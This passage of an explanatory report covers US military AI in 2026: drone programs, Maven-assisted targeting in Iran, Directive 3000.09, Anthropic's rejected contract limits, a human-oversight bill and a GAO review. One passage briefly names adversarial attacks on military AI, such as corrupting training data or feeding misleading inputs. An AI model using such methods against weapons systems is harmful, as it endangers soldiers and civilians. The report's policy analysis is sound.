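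The biggest sums are for drones. Lopez (2025) reported in *War Department asks industry to make more than 300K drones, quickly, cheaply* that the Pentagon asked manufacturers in December 2025 whether they could make some 300,000 of them quickly and cheaply. Companies compete for orders under the Drone Dominance program in trials called Gauntlets. Harper (2026) reported in *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest ‘Gauntlet’ for Drone Dominance Program* that after the second one, in September 2026, the Pentagon planned to buy about 60,000 drones from the top performers.

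Drone Dominance focuses on small first-person-view drones. The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group leads on larger one-way attack drones, according to a senator at a March 2026 hearing of the Senate Armed Services Committee. The group had $225 million in fiscal year 2026, and the Pentagon requested nearly $55 billion for 2027, about 240 times as much. The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon’s $55 Billion Bet on Future War* quotes a Senate speaker who warned that the military was joining AI targeting to autonomous munitions at a pace that Directive 3000.09 "was not designed to contemplate."

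On September 30, Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring the military's drone operations together (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). He also announced a study called Project Meridian, led by Elon Musk, Newt Gingrich and Palmer Luckey. Turse (2026) argued in *Pete Hegseth’s Military of the Future* that the plans invite conflicts of interest. Luckey, a founder of Anduril, is the clearest case. Anduril and Palantir have led the growth in the Pentagon's AI contracts, according to the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute.

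### Maven in the Iran war

Maven began in 2017 as a project to find objects in images and video, so analysts could go straight to anything unusual. By 2026 it was central to how the US military chose targets in Iran. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, told a House committee in May that the war was validating the approach. In written testimony, Stanley (2026) reported four times as many users, eight times as much daily AI data consumption and faster coordination of targeting at Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East.

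Those figures show that people used the software heavily and that it sped up their work, but not how often it was right. Stanley described Maven's tools as amplifying human judgment. To check that, an outsider would need to know how many of the software's suggestions people rejected and how many they should have rejected.

The reported pace of 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours averages one every 86 seconds, but each review could have taken longer. Twenty teams working in parallel would have had nearly half an hour per target, and planners had presumably prepared many of the targets before the war. The public doesn't know how many people checked the targets or how long they took. Bateman and Manson (2026), in *Inside the Pentagon’s AI War Machine*, note that key details of the war remain hidden, including which decisions the military has automated and how well the AI performs.

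A person still has to act on Maven's suggestions, so it is not an autonomous weapon. Most US rules on autonomy cover weapons that attack on their own, so they apply only indirectly to Maven, which probably influenced far more strikes in Iran than those weapons did.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Pentagon first issued Directive 3000.09 in 2012 and rewrote it in 2023. The directive requires designers to build autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." It neither defines "appropriate" nor requires a human in the loop. In a 2018 paper for United Nations talks, the US government said that the right level varies with the weapon and the situation, and that human judgment need not mean manual control of the weapon.

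Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before development begins and again before troops receive them. The weapons must pass realistic tests and stay within the time and area the commander sets. If they can't stay within those limits, they must break off the attack or get instructions from the operator. Some weapons are exempt from the senior review, including supervised systems that defend a ship or base against sudden attack. The deputy defense secretary can also waive it for urgent military need.

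Suppose a commander learns that mobile missile launchers are hidden in an empty stretch of desert. The commander sends an attack drone to search an area ten kilometers wide for forty minutes, programmed to attack only launchers. The drone finds one and destroys it.

No human was in the loop, but the attack could still comply with the directive, provided the drone had passed its reviews. The commander had judged that the area held no civilians, that the software could recognize a launcher and that little was likely to change in forty minutes. If the box were on the edge of a town, where water trucks about the size of a launcher used the road, giving the same order with the same drone and software could show far too little judgment.

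This is a reasonable way to think about force, because a careful decision at launch may be better than a hurried one based on a blurry picture. But there is little guidance on how much judgment is enough, either for the commander or for an investigator after a mistake.

Critics also object that the directive is only Pentagon policy. In a June letter to the armed services committees, ARI (2026) argued that federal law doesn't clearly stop AI-enabled weapons from selecting and killing a person without real human control. Faith groups warned in an April letter published by ARI (2026) that the defense secretary can change the guidance at any time without Congress. A critic named Tsotniashvili told Small Wars Journal (2026) that officials could reinterpret, waive or quietly revise such directives.

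This is a realistic concern, because the Pentagon rewrote the directive in 2023 and the June 2026 memorandum orders another update. Even so, the law of war requires commanders to distinguish civilians from fighters whatever the directive says. But US law lacks a clear rule about how much a person must do before a particular weapon attacks.

### Anthropic's refusal

Anthropic tried to get the military to promise by contract not to use Claude in weapons that identify and fire on targets without human input, according to the Brennan Center's *The Military’s Use of AI, Explained* (2026). Anthropic also tried to bar the use of Claude to spy on Americans, for example by analyzing their location records.

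The Pentagon rejected those limits on February 27. Its position follows from the January strategy, which calls for models without company restrictions on lawful military use. A good argument for this position is that elected officials and the commanders under them, not a software supplier, answer for how the country fights. A company could also change its policy during a war, or disagree with the military about whether a system counts as fully autonomous, leaving troops reliant on a tool that might become unavailable.

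Anthropic also has a good argument. A developer knows where its model fails, and no law requires it to sell the model for a purpose it considers unsafe. If federal law already required human control, the company would have had less reason to ask for it in a contract.

Human Rights Watch's *US Military’s Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) treats the rejection as a clear sign that the Pentagon is unlikely to uphold meaningful safeguards. That goes a little far, because the Pentagon could refuse to let a supplier set the limit and still set a strict one itself. But it had just told its staff to put speed first, so Human Rights Watch's concern is understandable.

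The Pentagon later labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk, and the company challenged the label in court. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full federal appeals court in Washington to rehear the case, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026). The Pentagon declined to comment on the litigation.

The limit on weapons was also narrower than the publicity might suggest, covering only weapons that fire without human input. It apparently would have allowed an AI to suggest targets to people who then approve the strikes, as the Post reported that Claude did with Maven in Iran.

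### The argument over human approval

People who want to give weapons more autonomy usually cite speed first. A ship attacked by dozens of missiles may have seconds to respond, and it will probably be lost if a sailor has to approve every interception. Even lawmakers who want stricter rules accept this, since the House bill they introduced in July exempts missile defense.

Jamming is a separate problem, since it can cut the link a drone needs to get approval. General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said US forces must expect to be "hunted by autonomous systems, jammed across the spectrum, and tracked in real time" (Harper, 2026, *Joint Chiefs chairman says U.S. forces must prepare to be ‘hunted’*). If both sides are jamming and only one has weapons that can keep fighting without a link, the other could lose many soldiers because its rules require approval.

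The number of drones also matters, because the Pentagon has asked about making 300,000 and can't easily train a skilled pilot for each one it might fly. Rivals may not wait to use autonomous weapons, either. In August 2026, The New York Times published a story by Andrew Kramer headlined "A Drone Killed Three Ukrainians. It Was Guided Entirely by A.I." The headline suggests that drones able to choose their own targets are close, though the headline alone doesn't establish that this one did so.

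Critics worry most about mistakes. A tired soldier who misidentifies a truck makes one error, but a software flaw can cause the same error on every drone with the same update. An enemy can also cause errors deliberately. *Hands on the Trigger* lists several methods, such as corrupting a system's training data or feeding it misleading inputs. This partly answers the argument from jamming, because an enemy that can't cut the link may try to fool the software instead.

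Escalation is harder to judge because there are few real cases. The fear is that two countries' autonomous systems could respond to each other's errors before any leader knew that fighting had begun. Requiring a person to approve each attack slows that process. In a crisis, the benefits of that delay might outweigh the drawbacks, though during a war they probably wouldn't.

As with the triage software, another concern is who would be to blame for a wrongful death. The commander who launched the drone did not choose the victim, and the programmer did not decide to use it in that battle.

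Human approval only addresses these problems if people actually evaluate what they approve. ARI's report argues that supervision by a human on the loop fails under realistic conditions because people tend to trust a machine's recommendation, have little time, and work much more slowly than the software, so they end up approving whatever appears. On September 16, witnesses similarly warned Congress that human approval may not ensure control because AI shortens the time available to intervene, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026).

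*Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, an undated notice from the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, probably describes the hearing. The commission is a congressional body that studies human rights but can't pass legislation. The witness list includes Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and the Carnegie Endowment but nobody from the Pentagon, so members heard a strong version of the critics' case, and the people who run the systems weren't there to dispute it.

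A deadly strike on a school in Minab, Iran, has also become part of this debate, but a strike on the wrong place doesn't by itself show what went wrong. The software could have misread the site, the intelligence could have been out of date, or the person approving the strike could have missed something plainly visible.

The critics' best objection, that people will approve whatever the software suggests, also weakens the case for the remedy many of them favor, a law requiring human approval. If they are right, such a law will create a record of who approved but add little safety. To improve safety, Congress would have to specify what the person must check.

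### A proposed legal minimum

The House bill tries to do that. On July 17, Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and Republican Tom Barrett introduced it, as Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026) reported. The text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act of 2026* (2026) covers any use of force involving an autonomous weapon or an "artificial intelligence-enabled system", so it would probably reach strikes planned with Maven as well as drones that attack on their own. It has three main requirements:

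- The Pentagon must identify the people responsible for authorizing, supervising and ending each use of force.
- Any decision to use such a system to kill intentionally must have "human oversight, approval, or a human-in-the-loop".
- For the first five years, a commander or operator must verify every target with a second source or with data that didn't come exclusively from AI.

The second requirement is weaker than it sounds because of the word "or". Oversight alone would be enough, so a human on the loop would satisfy it. The commander in the desert example might satisfy it just by deciding to launch, since that is a decision to use the system. In *Beyer, Barrett, Jacobs Introduce Bipartisan Legislation Requiring Human Control Over Autonomous Weapons* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), the sponsors say the bill would have people retain "appropriate levels of human judgment", the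 same phrase that critics of the directive find too vague.

The verification rule would change much more. The commander can't verify a launcher that the drone hasn't found yet, so unless satellite images had already shown that particular launcher, the drone would have to report back and wait. That would put a person in the loop in practice and make the drone useless under heavy jamming. An analyst using Maven would have to look at something other than the software's own conclusion, which directly addresses rubber-stamping.

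However, a lawyer could read the wording as accepting any "secondary source", including a second AI program, and two programs trained on similar images may well make the same mistake. Axios describes the requirement as one for a non-AI source, which is presumably what the sponsors intended.

The bill would also require the Pentagon to report, within a year, how far the rules had prevented or delayed the use of force. This information would be useful whichever side is right, because both now argue about the drawbacks of human approval with very little public data. In June, a senator introduced a separate bill, the U.S. Senate's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (2026).

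### What the watchdog found

GAO's October review looked at whether the Pentagon was following its own policies on responsible AI. GAO surveyed ten parts of the department, including all the main military services, Special Operations Command and several intelligence and defense agencies. Each answered questions about one AI project, and the projects included automatic target recognition. These ten projects are under 3 percent of the department's 378 known uses of AI, and GAO cautions that the results don't represent the whole department.

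All ten respondents had taken at least one step to govern their project, and nine had set up oversight bodies or begun to. But four said that none of their project's requirements matched the Pentagon's principles for responsible AI, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases*. Four said their offices had not identified operational risks. Seven said someone would continuously monitor the system's outputs after deployment, and three didn't know.

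GAO ran the survey in the summer of 2025, before the "AI first" strategy, so the strategy can't have caused these gaps. But the strategy's instruction for the department to move faster came while the gaps still existed.

Some of the problems were practical. The Marine Corps said that the Pentagon's tools for responsible AI weren't available on classified systems, where much of the sensitive work happens. The Air Force said it could see too little of the data and algorithms behind companies' proprietary models. A commander would want that information when judging whether software can tell a launcher from a water truck.

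The central offices were struggling too. The council that coordinates responsible AI did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, and officials in four parts of the department said that during the gap they had run into problems the council might have helped with. Oliverio (2026) reported in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* that the division in charge had filled only three of its ten positions by February 2026.

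By April 2026, the Pentagon had completed 35 of the 64 tasks in its 2022 plan for responsible AI, or about 55 percent. Its target for the end of fiscal year 2025 had been 76 percent, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Pentagon Pushes Battlefield AI While Oversight Plan Falls Behind Its Own Targets* (2026). GAO found that the Pentagon was counting completed tasks and had no measure of whether they worked, so even finishing the list wouldn't prove that the AI was trustworthy.

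GAO recommended that the Pentagon give the council a charter and deal with the division's staffing needs. The Pentagon agreed to both in an email but gave no completion date. Its officials had already told GAO they were unlikely to fill the vacancies during the department's current reorganization.
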